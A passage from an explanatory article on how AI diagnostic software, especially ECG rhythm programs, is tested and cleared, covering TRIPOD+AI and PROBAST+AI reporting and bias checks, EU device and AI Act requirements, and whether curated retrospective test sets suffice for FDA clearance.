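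TRIPOD+AI (2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, asks researchers to describe the training and test data separately, including the number and location of the centres, and to point out differences between them. If they rebalanced the diagnoses for training, it asks them to explain how they did so and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. The inflated risks from Ozek's model for weak heart function show why this last item is useful.

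A paper can follow both checklists and still use an unrepresentative test set, as long as it describes the set honestly. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge whether the choice of data was sound. They rate the risk of bias separately from applicability, which is how well the patients match the question. Under the 2019 tool that PROBAST+AI updates, a case-control sample counts as a source of bias unless the analysis weights the results back to the population that supplied the cases. An enriched ECG set could therefore be acceptable only if its sampling fractions are known.

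Published studies often leave out basic information of this kind, as the reviews by Rutjes and Berger and their colleagues found.

### European requirements

In the European Union, independent certification companies called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The manufacturer must provide enough clinical evidence for the product's intended purpose, but the regulation sets no minimum number of test hospitals. The AI Act of 2024 adds that test data for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices, must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical setting in which the system will operate. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

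### Whether curated retrospective sets are enough for clearance

There are strong practical reasons to test on curated archive data. The FDA accepts that testing a device in ordinary care may be impractical when a disease is rare, and describes an enriched retrospective study as a possible substitute. The argument is stronger for ECG rhythm programs than for imaging software that assists a radiologist, because their output is the same on a stored trace as on a live one. A curated set also allows a fair comparison between a new program and an older one if both run on the same recordings.

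Critics can object that clearance lets a product into clinics, where the mix of patients and recordings differs from the test set and doctors have to act on the product's output. An archive study cannot measure how doctors respond to false alarms. Monitoring after release could reveal problems, but the FDA generally does not require a performance monitoring plan for a 510(k) product unless the rules for its device type call for one. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a fall in PPV from 80% to 30% might never lead to such a report.

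Much of this disagreement is about how patients are selected rather than the use of old recordings. The DeepRhythmAI study could estimate false-alarm rates from recordings that were years old because it sampled patients at random. A regulator could ask for a similar sample without requiring a prospective trial. If two cardiologists each spent a minute per ECG, reading 2,000 consecutive ECGs to add to an enriched set would take about 67 hours of their combined time. For a diagnosis that few of those patients have, 2,000 ECGs would be enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within about one percentage point.
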